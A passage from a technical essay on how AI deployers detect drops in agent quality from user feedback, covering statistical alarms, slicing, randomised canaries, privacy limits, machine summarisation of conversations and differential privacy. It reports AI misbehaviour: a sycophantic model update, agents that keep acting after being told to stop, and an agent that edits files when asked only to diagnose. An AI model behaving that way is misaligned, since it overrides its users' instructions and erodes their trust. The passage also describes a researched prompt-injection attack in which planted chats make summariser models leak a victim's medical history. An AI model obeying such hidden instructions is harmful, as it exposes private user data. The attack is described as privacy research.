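The last row of the table describes a slice, a part of the traffic that the deployer examines separately, such as one software version, server cluster or customer group. If a slice happened to contain exactly the affected 0.8% of conversations, it would reach 2,300 conversations when total traffic reached about 290,000. The deployer could then detect the fault with roughly one eightieth of the traffic it would need if it counted all conversations together.

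Slices rarely match a fault this exactly. The same fault might occur only on a server cluster that handles 4% of traffic, and affect a fifth of the conversations there. The deployer would then need about 43,000 conversations from the cluster, or 1.1 million in total, which is still far fewer than 24 million.

Counting a specific symptom can help as much as finding the right slice. In every 100,000 conversations, the fault adds 8 thumbs-down to the usual 1,000, an increase that is easy to miss. But suppose those eight users also write that the agent switched languages, a complaint that normally arrives once in 100,000 conversations. The count of that complaint rises from 1 to 9, and the formula requires only about 120,000 conversations per period. The formula is rough for such small counts, but in that many conversations the deployer would expect one or two of these complaints before the fault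 and eleven after it, which is hard to overlook. This may partly explain why Codex users' reports of language switching led to the discovery of a specific bug, while the general complaint that Codex had got worse did not.

A deployer with too little data will usually miss the fault. With a million conversations per period and 0.8% of them affected, it has about an 8% chance of measuring a significant rise. Only an estimate at least 3.4 times the true rise would pass the test, so any significant result will be an overestimate, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

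In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025) re-examine a study of 919 visits which reported that rounding the corners of website buttons raised clicks by 55%. They ran three new tests, each with about two million users or more, and estimated rises of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. Similarly, a deployer that detects a small fault because chance raised that week's count of complaints may go looking for a much bigger one.

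### Adding up small rises

The sample-size formula assumes a comparison between two fixed periods, but a deployer doesn't know in advance when a fault will begin. The deployer could test each day's count separately, but at the 5% level this would give a false alarm about every twenty days and would still miss a small rise that lasted for weeks.

A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, adds up small rises over time. Factories have long used it to monitor the quality of their products, and public health agencies use it to look for outbreaks. Each day the deployer calculates

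*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*),

where *x*(*t*) is the day's count and *k* is a reference value somewhat above the normal count. Days above *k* push the sum up and days below it pull the sum down. The sum can't fall below zero, since otherwise a long quiet spell would build up a large negative total that a new fault would have to cancel first. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold *h*.

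A smaller deployer might have 10,000 conversations and 100 thumbs-down on a normal day. If users complain independently and at a constant rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √100, or 10. The deployer sets *k* to 105 and *h* to 50. On day 4, a fault that affects 16% of conversations raises the expected count to 116.

| Day | Thumbs-down | Count minus *k* | Sum |
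|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 109 | +4 | 4 |
| 3 | 101 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 (fault begins) | 118 | +13 | 13 |
| 5 | 112 | +7 | 20 |
| 6 | 123 | +18 | 38 |
| 7 | 108 | +3 | 41 |
| 8 | 119 | +14 | 55 (alarm) |

None of these daily counts is alarming by itself. A simple rule that flags counts at least three standard deviations above normal, which is 130, would not have flagged any of them.

The best *k* depends on the size of the rise that the deployer most wants to catch. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard choice for detecting a rise from a mean of λ<sub>0</sub> to λ<sub>1</sub>:

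*k* = (λ<sub>1</sub> − λ<sub>0</sub>) / ln(λ<sub>1</sub> / λ<sub>0</sub>).

For a rise from 100 to 110 this gives 104.9, just under halfway between them. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that a small *k* suits small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones, and a large *k* does the opposite. The choice doesn't have to be perfect. A deployer that knew to expect 116 could use a *k* of 108 with a lower threshold and the same rate of false alarms, but would detect the rise less than half a day sooner.

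The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. Rogerson and Yamada, in *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts*, give an approximation for the average time between false alarms when *k* is half a standard deviation above normal:

2(e<sup>*a*</sup> − *a* − 1), with *a* = *h* + 1.166.

Here *h* is measured in standard deviations, so if the standard deviation is 10, a threshold of 50 corresponds to *h* = 5. A more general version of the approximation gives the average delay before a real rise triggers the alarm.

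| Threshold | Days between false alarms | Delay if the mean rises to 110 | Delay if it rises to 116 | Delay if it rises to 100.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 340 | 8 days | 4 days | 200 days |
| 50 | 940 | 10 days | 5 days | 490 days |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 50 is worthwhile because it makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays real ones by a day or two. For the fault that affects 0.8% of traffic, shown in the last column, the alarm is nearly useless because it takes 490 days to sound, and a false alarm would come after 940 days anyway.

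A deployer with a hundred times as much traffic would get 10,000 thumbs-down a day with a standard deviation of 100, and the same fault would add 80 a day. The equivalent alarm would sound much sooner, after about 15 days, if nothing else disturbed the counts.

These figures assume that the deployer knows its normal daily count. If it estimates the mean from 20 ordinary days, it can easily be wrong by two thumbs-down a day. If it estimates 100 and the true mean is 102, false alarms come about every 200 days instead of every 940.

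Heidema and colleagues mention a common recommendation to observe at least 200 periods before monitoring begins, which is hard for anyone who updates an agent several times a month. Their simulations show that even more data may not be enough when counts are small. With an average of one event per ten periods, a baseline of 1,000 periods still left the time between false alarms uncertain by 44%. They raise the alarm threshold to allow for this uncertainty, although this makes detection slower. On records of chikungunya infections in returning travellers, a version of this method that also used prior knowledge about the disease detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm.

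### Repeat reporters and publicity

Real complaints aren't independent, so their number varies more than it would under a Poisson distribution. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that a deployer should treat interactions with a language model as a connected sequence, because users adapt to earlier answers and feedback affects later answers. Xie proposes using alarms to detect when scores such as users' corrections depart from what the recent past would predict, but doesn't test such an alarm on real traffic.

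Repeated reports from the same people are the easiest kind of dependence to calculate. Suppose an average of 50 users send one report each on a normal day, and another 10 send five each. The average is still 100 reports. But the number of people in each group varies by chance, and each extra heavy reporter adds five reports at once. The variance is therefore

50 × 1² + 10 × 5² = 300,

and the standard deviation is about 17 instead of 10. A comparison between two periods needs three times as many conversations. The alarm with *k* at 105 and a threshold of 50 now gives a false alarm about every six weeks instead of every two and a half years.

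Counting each reporting user once a day removes most of this effect. If the deployer wants to keep counting reports, it can measure the variance from past days instead of assuming that it equals the mean. A rate per conversation has the same problem, because one user may have many conversations. Kohavi and colleagues, in their study of buttons, warn against treating one person's visits as independent. They recommend analysing results by user or correcting the variance with the delta method.

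Publicity is harder to deal with because it affects many users at once. The large deployer gets 10,000 thumbs-down a day. If news, holidays and product announcements typically move everyone's complaint rate up or down by 5% from one day to the next, they add a variance of 500² to the Poisson variance of 10,000, which raises the standard deviation from 100 to about 510. The fault's 80 extra complaints are then less than a sixth of a standard deviation, down from 0.8. More traffic would hardly help, because publicity would move the larger counts by 5% too.

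Collecting data for longer averages out temporary fluctuations, but it doesn't remove trends. In the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, the rejection rate for the same pair of models rose each month by roughly a tenth of its average, while the small fault raises the thumbs-down rate by only 0.8%. The 24 million conversations are therefore a minimum, sufficient only if nothing else moves the rate by a similar amount between the two periods, which seems unlikely for any popular agent.

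The deployer can model the predictable part of this variation. For respiratory infections at clinics in Boston, Rogerson and Yamada modelled the expected number of visits using the month, whether it was a weekend, and a long-term trend. The same approach would prevent an alarm every Monday when office workers return to an agent. But Rogerson and Yamada warn that if the model predicts counts poorly, alarms will reflect its errors more than any real problem.

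### The cost of watching many slices

Examining slices separately reduces dilution, but each additional test can raise a false alarm. If one of 200 slices has changed, and each test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the deployer should expect 0.8 real alarms and about 10 false ones (199 × 0.05), so only about 7% of the alarms would be real.

This seems to contradict the 5% significance level, but 5% is the share of unchanged slices that raise an alarm. The share of alarms that come from unchanged slices is a different quantity, which Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, call the false positive risk. They calculate it as

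απ / [απ + power × (1 − π)],

where α is the false-alarm rate and π is the share of slices, or experiments, in which nothing has changed. In the example, π is 0.995 and the result is 93%.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer apply the formula to companies' experiments with new features, where real effects are much more common. About a third of tested ideas at Microsoft succeeded, which gives a false positive risk of only 5.9%. At Airbnb's search team, where 8% succeeded, the risk is 26%. They halve α because they count only improvements. A deployer that investigates only rises in complaints can also halve α, but even then only 14% of its alarms would be real. A small slice may also have too few conversations for 80% power. At 20% power, with alarms for both rises and falls, only 2% of alarms would be real.

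The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 200 slices, each test must pass at 0.05/200, or 0.00025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 200 below about 5%. The measured difference must then exceed 3.66 standard errors instead of 1.96, so a fully affected slice needs about 6,000 conversations instead of 2,300. A busy slice can easily supply that many, but in a slice with only 2,300, the power falls from 80% to about 20%.

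The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The deployer calculates a p-value for each slice, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 200 slices and a limit of 5%, it compares the smallest with a threshold of 0.00025, the second with 0.0005 and the tenth with 0.0025. It finds the last p-value below its threshold and flags that slice and all those before it. The method helps when a fault has spread to ten or twenty slices, but when only one has changed, it is hardly less strict than Bonferroni. Its standard guarantee also depends on how the tests are related, and they can be related here because one conversation can belong to several slices, such as a software version and a customer group.

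Such statistical corrections matter even when real changes are fairly common. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) simulated experiments in which 80% of the tested changes had no effect. Without a suitable correction, up to half of the apparent discoveries were false.

The deployer can also test again on new data before anyone investigates. If it repeats the test for every slice that raised an alarm, it should expect 0.64 real alarms and 0.5 false ones to remain. More than half of the remaining alarms are then real, but the deployer has to wait for a second sample and misses some more real changes. The second sample must not include the conversations that caused the first alarm.

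Checking every day adds chances for a false alarm, just as checking more slices does. Rogerson and Yamada monitored 287 districts of Boston for 303 days, which is nearly 87,000 checks. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, they set each district's threshold so that false alarms would come about 1.7 million days apart. Alarms still went off in 58 districts. These were probably not due to chance, since cases across the whole region had risen by 10%, from 33.4 to 36.8 a day. Adjusting for multiple testing limits false alarms caused by chance, but a general rise can still set off alarms in many places at once.

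### Comparing the mix of complaints

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took each drug, so they use disproportionality analysis, which compares the share of one drug's reports that name a given symptom with the share for all other drugs. A deployer can compare slices of its users, such as those on different versions of an agent, in the same way. Suppose 400 users of a new version and 3,000 users of other versions send a report in the same week.

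| | Reports of language switching | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Other versions | 30 | 2,970 | 3,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second:

(40/400) / (30/3,000) = 10% / 1% = 10.

Its uncertainty is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses the standard formula, in which the standard error of the logarithm is

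√(1/40 − 1/400 + 1/30 − 1/3,000) ≈ 0.236.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.3 to 15.9. Common criteria for a signal are a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from what chance would give) of at least 4, and an interval entirely above 1. This example meets them easily, with a chi-squared statistic of about 137.

The ratio is useful because a general rise in reporting cancels out. If a news story made everyone twice as likely to report every kind of problem, the counts would be 80 of 800 and 60 of 6,000, and the ratio would still be 10. It would also stay at 10 if only the new version's users became twice as likely to report everything, perhaps because that version has a more obvious report button.

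If publicity instead doubled reports of language switching for every version, the counts would be 80 of 440 and 60 of 3,030, and the ratio would fall slightly to 9.2. A closely related measure, the reporting odds ratio, would stay at 11. It divides the reports that name the symptom by those that don't in each group, then divides the first result by the second, which before the doubling gives (40/360) / (30/2,970). The odds ratio is unaffected by any change in reporting that multiplies all reports from the slice by one factor and all reports of the symptom by another.

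The ratio can't correct for publicity about one symptom in one slice. A popular post about language switching in the new version would raise the ratio even if every version switched languages equally often. Checking when the ratio rose can help, since a ratio that was already high before the post appeared is better evidence of a real difference than one that jumped afterwards.

The method can also miss real faults. If a fault makes every kind of complaint more common in one slice by the same factor, the shares don't change. If it affects all slices equally, there is no unaffected slice to compare against. An unrelated wave of complaints can hide a symptom too, which drug-safety researchers call masking. If a cut in usage limits brought the new version 400 extra reports, language switching would make up 40 of 800 reports instead of 40 of 400, and the ratio would drop from 10 to 5.

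Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) stress in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* that the ratio doesn't measure risk. A ratio of 10 doesn't mean the new version switches languages ten times as often. If the new version fixed nine-tenths of the other problems that users report, language switching would grow from 1% of reports to about 9% without becoming any more common. To rule this out, a deployer can check whether reports of language switching per conversation also rose.

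Cutroneo and colleagues recommend disproportionality as a first screening step, followed by a careful reading of the reports, which would show, for example, whether one angry user had sent 30 of the 40. The screening also needs its own correction for multiple testing, since 50 symptoms in 200 slices make 10,000 ratios. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* adds the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the usual criteria for this reason.

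### Comparing random groups at the same time

A before-and-after comparison works only if nothing but the agent has changed. Constant differences between users cancel out if the same mix of people uses the agent in both periods. But publicity, rising expectations, a new mix of tasks or an influx of beginners can still confound the comparison by changing the counts at the same time as the agent changes.

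Comparing two slices over the same days cancels out anything that affects both equally, such as a holiday. But the slices may have different users. People who install a new version on its first day are probably more experienced than those who wait, and they may give the agent harder work.

Random assignment deals with both problems. The deployer gives the new version to a random group of users while another random group stays on the old one. Both groups see the same news and contain a similar mix of people and tasks, apart from chance differences that the standard error already covers. Software companies call this a canary test when they use it to check a release on a small share of traffic. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix runs these tests and notes that the randomised design can show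 that the new software caused the difference.

| Possible confounder | Before and after | Two slices at the same time | Random groups at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, holidays or rising expectations | Remains | Removed if both slices react alike | Removed |
| Different users or tasks | Removed only if the mix stays the same | Remains | Removed, apart from chance |
| A report button that changed with the new version | Remains | Remains | Remains |
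| Users who know they have the new version | Remains | Remains | Remains unless the deployer hides the version |

The deployer should assign each user to one version, since someone whose conversations alternated between versions might blame one for a fault in the other. It should also check the group sizes. Kohavi and colleagues describe a Wikimedia test of a donation box that showed an implausible 15% fall. A bug had let the treatment group's share of the data, which should have stayed at 50%, drift between 50% and 100%. If an agent's software crashes before saving a conversation, the new version's group could lose its worst sessions, making that version look better than it is. Too few conversations in that group would be a warning.

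Engineers check results repeatedly so they can stop a bad release early. With an ordinary test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's developers were checking repeatedly with tests designed to be used once. Lindon and colleagues replaced these with sequential tests, which require stronger evidence to keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often anyone checks. The test can then end quickly if a fault is large, but takes longer if it is small. According to *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a regression that adjusts for other known characteristics can shorten such tests further.

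Lindon and colleagues also compare whole distributions, because an average can hide a serious problem. At Netflix, the average wait before a film starts may stay the same while a few viewers wait far longer. An agent's average number of corrections per session could stay the same if easy tasks became slightly easier and a few long tasks began to fail badly.

Randomisation doesn't reduce dilution, though. The deployer needs 2,300 conversations in each group to detect a fault in the new version that doubles the thumbs-down rate in every conversation, but 24 million per group if the fault affects only 0.8% of them. A canary that receives 1% of a million daily conversations would take more than six years to collect that many. Randomisation also doesn't make thumbs-down a better measure of quality. The sycophantic GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's A/B test, which was a randomised comparison, because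 users liked it.

The deployer also needs two versions to compare. A fault in servers that both groups share will affect both, and gradual changes in an agent's memory happen without a new release to test. Keeping a small random group on an old version for several months would help separate changes in the agent from changes in users' expectations, although those users would miss the improvements.

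## What privacy rules let a deployer see

When complaints rise, a deployer's own rules may stop its engineers from reading the conversations that would show what went wrong. Anthropic had this problem in 2025, when server faults made some of Claude's answers worse. In its account of the episode, the company wrote that its privacy and security controls limited how and when engineers could see users' conversations, particularly those that nobody had submitted as feedback. These controls protected users but kept engineers from seeing the failed exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

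Counts of ratings reveal much less about people than full conversations do. A deployer can compare thumbs-down rates between two versions of an agent using only the version number and rating for each conversation. But an engineer trying to reproduce a fault may need the exact prompt, the files the agent opened and its earlier answers, which could include a patient's diagnosis or a company's unreleased code.

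According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code collects session ratings and transcripts separately. When the program asks how a session is going, it records only the rating. It then asks whether Anthropic may look at the transcript, and sends nothing from the user's machine for that purpose unless the user agrees.

Reported sessions are also hard to interpret without ordinary ones for comparison. Suppose 60 of 100 reported sessions contain an ambiguous instruction. That would be a useful clue if only 10% of all sessions contained one, but not if 60% did. To measure the overall rate, a person or software has to examine unreported sessions, which the privacy controls protect most.

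### What a report sends

Deployers differ in how much of the conversation they collect with a rating, and the same company often has different rules for consumers and businesses. The table compares 2026 terms from *Data usage*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Google's privacy guide for Workspace, its office software.

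| Product and type of feedback | What the deployer receives | Retention | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for businesses, thumbs | Whole conversation, without raw content from connected tools | Up to 5 years | Allowed |
| Claude Code, feedback command | Full conversation history, including code | 5 years | Allowed |
| Claude Code, survey | Rating, plus the transcript if the user agrees | Up to 6 months for transcripts | Not allowed |
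| ChatGPT for consumers, thumbs | Whole conversation | No period given | Allowed, even if the user has opted out of training |
| Gemini for consumers, with activity saving off | Last 24 hours of chats, with uploads and data from connected apps | Up to 3 years | Allowed |
| Gemini in Workspace apps | Rating and comments, plus the prompt and answer if the user ticks a box | Up to 18 months | Not for the models behind Workspace |

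Google is the most explicit about who reads consumers' reports. Specially trained teams review them, and Google keeps the reviewed material separate from the user's account. Anthropic removes user and customer identifiers from business users' ratings before using them. The feedback command in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sends a category and an optional note, and adds recent session logs only if the user chooses to include them (*Codex Telemetry*, 2026).

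These rules limit what a deployer can learn about drift. Once Anthropic removes the identifiers, its analysts can't easily tell whether 30 complaints came from 30 people or from one. Anthropic also promises not to combine the feedback with the user's other conversations, so the analysts can't check whether the same request worked for that person a month earlier. Because the reports exclude raw content from connected tools, a complaint that Claude misquoted a document in Google Drive may arrive without the document.

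Retention periods limit how far back an investigation can go. Under an August 2025 version of *Data usage*, Anthropic stored feedback transcripts from Claude Code for 30 days. Under those terms, a transcript submitted on 5 August 2025, when the first of that summer's faults began, would have expired on 4 September, the day Anthropic deployed a fix. If a deployer keeps transcripts for five years, it can relabel old complaints whenever it changes its detector. But Anthropic normally keeps business customers' other Claude Code sessions for 30 days, so after a month it has those customers' complaints but not their ordinary sessions from the same period.

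The terms probably also affect who complains. A ChatGPT user who has opted out of training may put a whole conversation back into the training data by pressing thumbs-down. Users who care most about privacy therefore have a good reason not to rate anything, and a deployer that changes its terms may also change how often users report problems.

### Customers missing from the sample

Many businesses buy a service with zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. Claude Code never asks users in organisations with zero retention to share a transcript. Under OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, accounts with zero retention can't opt in to sharing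 feedback, and for other organisations that use its API, feedback sharing is off until an owner enables it.

A customer may also send no reports because its feedback tool is turned off. Claude Code's feedback command is off by default for people who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, although the survey still runs. Microsoft lets a company's IT staff turn off feedback in Copilot, and Anthropic gives owners of business accounts a similar option.

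This biases the sample because these customers do different work from everyone else. Suppose 30% of an agent's sessions belong to businesses without data retention, and a new fault in reading contracts affects 5% of those sessions but only 0.1% of the others. The true fault rate is

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 1.57%.

An engineer who checks a random sample of the visible sessions will estimate about 0.1%. A larger sample won't correct this, because it would still exclude the missing sessions.

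When a deployer gains or loses access to some customers' complaints, the complaint rate can change even if the agent's behaviour hasn't, just as it can when many new users arrive. If businesses complain more often than consumers and then switch to a contract that hides their complaints, the measured rate falls. The deployer can avoid this error by comparing only customers whose complaints it could see in both periods.

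Anthropic changed its data retention rules twice in 2026. From 9 June, it kept prompts and answers for 30 days on Claude Fable 5 and its other most capable models, with no zero-retention option. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that this had prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models. In September, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention as a temporary measure. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this was still an exception to a 30-day default in November.

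Neither policy would have given Anthropic a good view of how its agents performed at those firms. Under the June rule, the firms avoided the models, and under the September exception, they could use them without leaving transcripts. Even where Anthropic kept the data, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives safety work as the purpose of retention, so engineers investigating ordinary quality complaints may not have had access.

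Both companies are now building systems that monitor such customers without showing their conversations to the company's staff. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, software looks for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI requires customers who combine it with zero retention to provide storage that they control. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system in which the customer's own staff receive and review the alerts.

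The companies designed these systems mainly to catch misuse, such as cyberattacks. But OpenAI also mentions agents that keep acting after someone has told them to stop, a case close to the corrections discussed here. A deployer could use the same design to count complaints by running a detector inside the customer's storage and receiving a weekly total. The deployer's staff couldn't read the flagged messages to check whether the detector was right, so they would need the customer to label a sample.

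A business that builds an agent on another company's model is often better placed to track user corrections than the model's maker. It can log its users' conversations, count the corrections and tell the maker when something changes.

### Grouping conversations by machine

When a deployer does hold the conversations, software can summarise them so that fewer people need to read them. In 2024 Anthropic introduced a system for this called Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe its main steps:

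1. A small language model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, and a standard algorithm groups the embeddings that lie close together.
3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or users. The minimum might be 50 conversations.
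4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group, along with some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
5. Another model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that score below 3.

A user might write that the agent has again deleted the invoices of a named bakery. The first model could reduce this to "user reports that the agent deleted business files", and an analyst would see only a group of several hundred complaints about deleted files. *Clio* (2024) tested the privacy of each step on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and reports that private information had fallen to undetectable levels by the end.

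However, hiding small groups also hides new faults. In the earlier example of language switching, eleven complaints in about 120,000 conversations were enough to reveal a fault. A system with a minimum group size of 50 would show none of them. At the same rate, the deployer would need about 560,000 conversations before the group appeared, or more if the algorithm scattered the complaints among groups about coding, translation and homework.

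A deployer that already knows what to look for can use a simpler method. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, filters removed details such as phone numbers and email addresses before the researchers received the data. Language models then classified the conversations, and the researchers analysed files containing only the classifications and other measurements. They published only figures that covered more than 200 users. This method works well for tracking a known complaint, but it can't reveal a complaint that nobody has written a category for.

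### An attack on machine-written summaries

Clio's protections depend on language models following their instructions, and Annamalai and colleagues showed how an outsider could subvert those protections. In their scenario, an attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease from the published summaries. The attacker writes a chat that mentions these details, so that the system will probably group it with the victim's chat. Hidden instructions in the attacker's chat tell the first model to copy the text unchanged and the later model to reveal the victim's disease.

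If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies. The system then discards the group unless the victim's conversation joins it. In tests on a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats, the attack extracted the victim's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the answers it gave with high confidence were almost always right. The final privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

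Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the system analysed many at once, such as 100,000. The attacker also has to see the summaries, which is easier when a company publishes them than when only its own engineers can read them. Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. In August 2026 it reported that outside testers could not identify any users in a pilot that opened the system to external researchers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't cover an attacker who knows a study's design and plants conversations in advance. They favour formal privacy guarantees, and one of them, Kairouz, helped develop a system that provides such guarantees.

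### Adding noise to the counts

The usual formal guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what the deployer releases. Let *M* be the program that produces the released figures, and let *x* and *x*′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *E* of possible results,

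Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.105. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether a particular conversation was in the data.

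The deployer can protect a count in this way by adding a random number from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. That is 70% of a count of 20 but only 0.14% of a count of 10,000. With this much noise, a count of 20 complaints would appear as zero or less about 7% of the time.

Detecting a change is harder still, because the deployer compares two noisy counts. The noise adds a variance of 200 to each count, on top of ordinary chance variation. If complaints follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error of a rise from 20 to 40 is √(20 + 40), or 7.7, without the noise and √(20 + 40 + 400), or 21.4, with it.

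| Complaints before and after | Rise in standard errors, exact counts | Rise in standard errors, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 200 and 300 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 and 10,500 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The noise hides a doubling in the small group but doesn't noticeably obscure a 5% rise in the large one. This conflicts with the advice to look for faults in small slices. If a deployer divides 10,000 complaints equally among 200 slices, each slice has 50 complaints and its own noise with a standard deviation of 14.

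Choosing ε = 1 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 1.4, which would make small groups usable again, but with much weaker protection. Protecting people instead of single conversations requires more noise. If one user may contribute ten conversations to a count, hiding that user's presence takes ten times as much noise, which raises the standard deviation to 141 at ε = 0.1. Counting each user only once avoids this increase, but someone who complains every week for a year still appears in 52 releases, and by the simplest calculation their combined ε is 5.2.

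### Private summaries in practice

*Urania*, by Google researchers Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), applies differential privacy to whole collections of conversations. Like Clio, it starts by turning summaries of conversations into embeddings, but it uses a private algorithm to find the centres of the groups. It then adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a final model writes a description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation. The privacy guarantee therefore holds even if a language model makes a mistake or follows a malicious instruction.

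The privacy protection removed detail. Liu, Cohen and colleagues ran the system on public chat logs and measured how many topics it preserved from a non-private system modelled on Clio. It covered 72% of the topics and produced about 3,700 groups under the weakest protection they tried, but only 8% and about 300 groups under the strongest. Even at the strongest setting, the values of ε added up to about 5, fifty times the value in the example above. The researchers couldn't determine which topics had disappeared, but complaints about a new fault would be at risk because they are rare at first.

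The keyword list creates another blind spot. If the list has no term for language switching, the final description can't mention it, however many users complain. A deployer that wants to detect drift would have to update the keywords and groups as new conversations arrive, which the researchers describe as an open problem.

Work from 2026 emphasizes direct counts more. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applied Urania to real requests to Google's image generator, Nano Banana, and added multiple-choice questions about each conversation. A deployer could ask whether the user said the agent had ignored an instruction, then release the total with noise added.

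*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that group sizes don't give the total for a predefined concept, since complaints about deleted files, for example, could be spread among groups about accounting, photographs and programming. The method therefore releases a private summary of the whole collection and uses a language model only to put it into words. *SHIP* (2026) arranges private findings in a hierarchy, which could let an analyst move from a broad complaint to narrower ones, though its experiments used public and synthetic data. For monitoring, private totals of known complaints look more practical than private discovery of new ones, because large totals lose so little accuracy.

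### Other people's data and confidential code

A user who agrees to share a conversation may also be sharing information about people who never agreed. If an agent has read the user's email, the conversation may include what colleagues wrote, and feedback on Gemini can include data from connected apps. Shared coding sessions may also expose an employer's secrets. Before Claude Code uploads a transcript from the survey, it removes text that matches known patterns for API keys and tokens, the codes that give programs access to online services, but it sends source code and file contents unchanged. Its feedback command can also open an issue in a public repository if the user chooses.

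In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects these other people as well as the user. A deployer needs a legal basis for using their data and may collect and keep only what its purpose requires. Google relies on "legitimate interests" as its basis for fixing bugs and for handling information about others that users give Gemini, and people may have a right to object. The GDPR still applies to a transcript with the account numbers removed if the text identifies someone.

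Deleting a chat doesn't always delete the copies that reviewers use. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic removes deleted consumer chats from its systems within 30 days but keeps data submitted with feedback for five years. Google likewise keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes the originals from their activity history.

A business that shares data with OpenAI confirms that it has the necessary permissions, and OpenAI asks it to leave out anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary. A law firm whose agent misreads contracts may therefore be unable to send the contract that shows the fault. It could write an artificial contract instead, and if the agent misreads that too, engineers have an example they can use freely. But if the fault depends on something the firm had to leave out, the agent may read the artificial contract correctly.

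## Sorting reports and tracing them to a cause

Even when engineers are free to read a report, they may not learn much from it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one user writes that the coding agent keeps hanging and asks whether there is an outage. Another thinks it was better before its general release, and others add only that they have the same problem. The cause could be a server failure, a new model or a fault in one code editor, and these users may not all have the same problem.

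Triage means sorting user reports by urgency and likely cause, so that staff investigate the most useful ones first. The deployer attaches technical details to each report, removes duplicates, groups the rest by symptom and ranks the groups by severity and novelty. Engineers then try to reproduce the fault and test possible causes one at a time.

### Recording what the user was running

Users can describe what an agent did, but they seldom know which server answered them. The harness can record this automatically, along with the software version, the model, its settings and the tools connected to it. Suppose 40 users report the same symptom in a week, and 30 of their sessions ran on a server cluster that handles a tenth of the traffic. If the cluster had nothing to do with the fault, engineers would expect about four of the sessions to have run there. The cluster is therefore a good place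 to start investigating, although engineers who check hundreds of clusters will find a few with unusually many reports by chance.

A precise description from the user helps too. In another forum post, *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, a user complains that Codex sometimes edits files when asked only for a diagnosis. Engineers can test for this by giving several versions of the agent a diagnostic task and checking whether any files change. The same user's general impression that Codex had become uncontrolled would be much harder to test.

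### Removing irrelevant and duplicate reports

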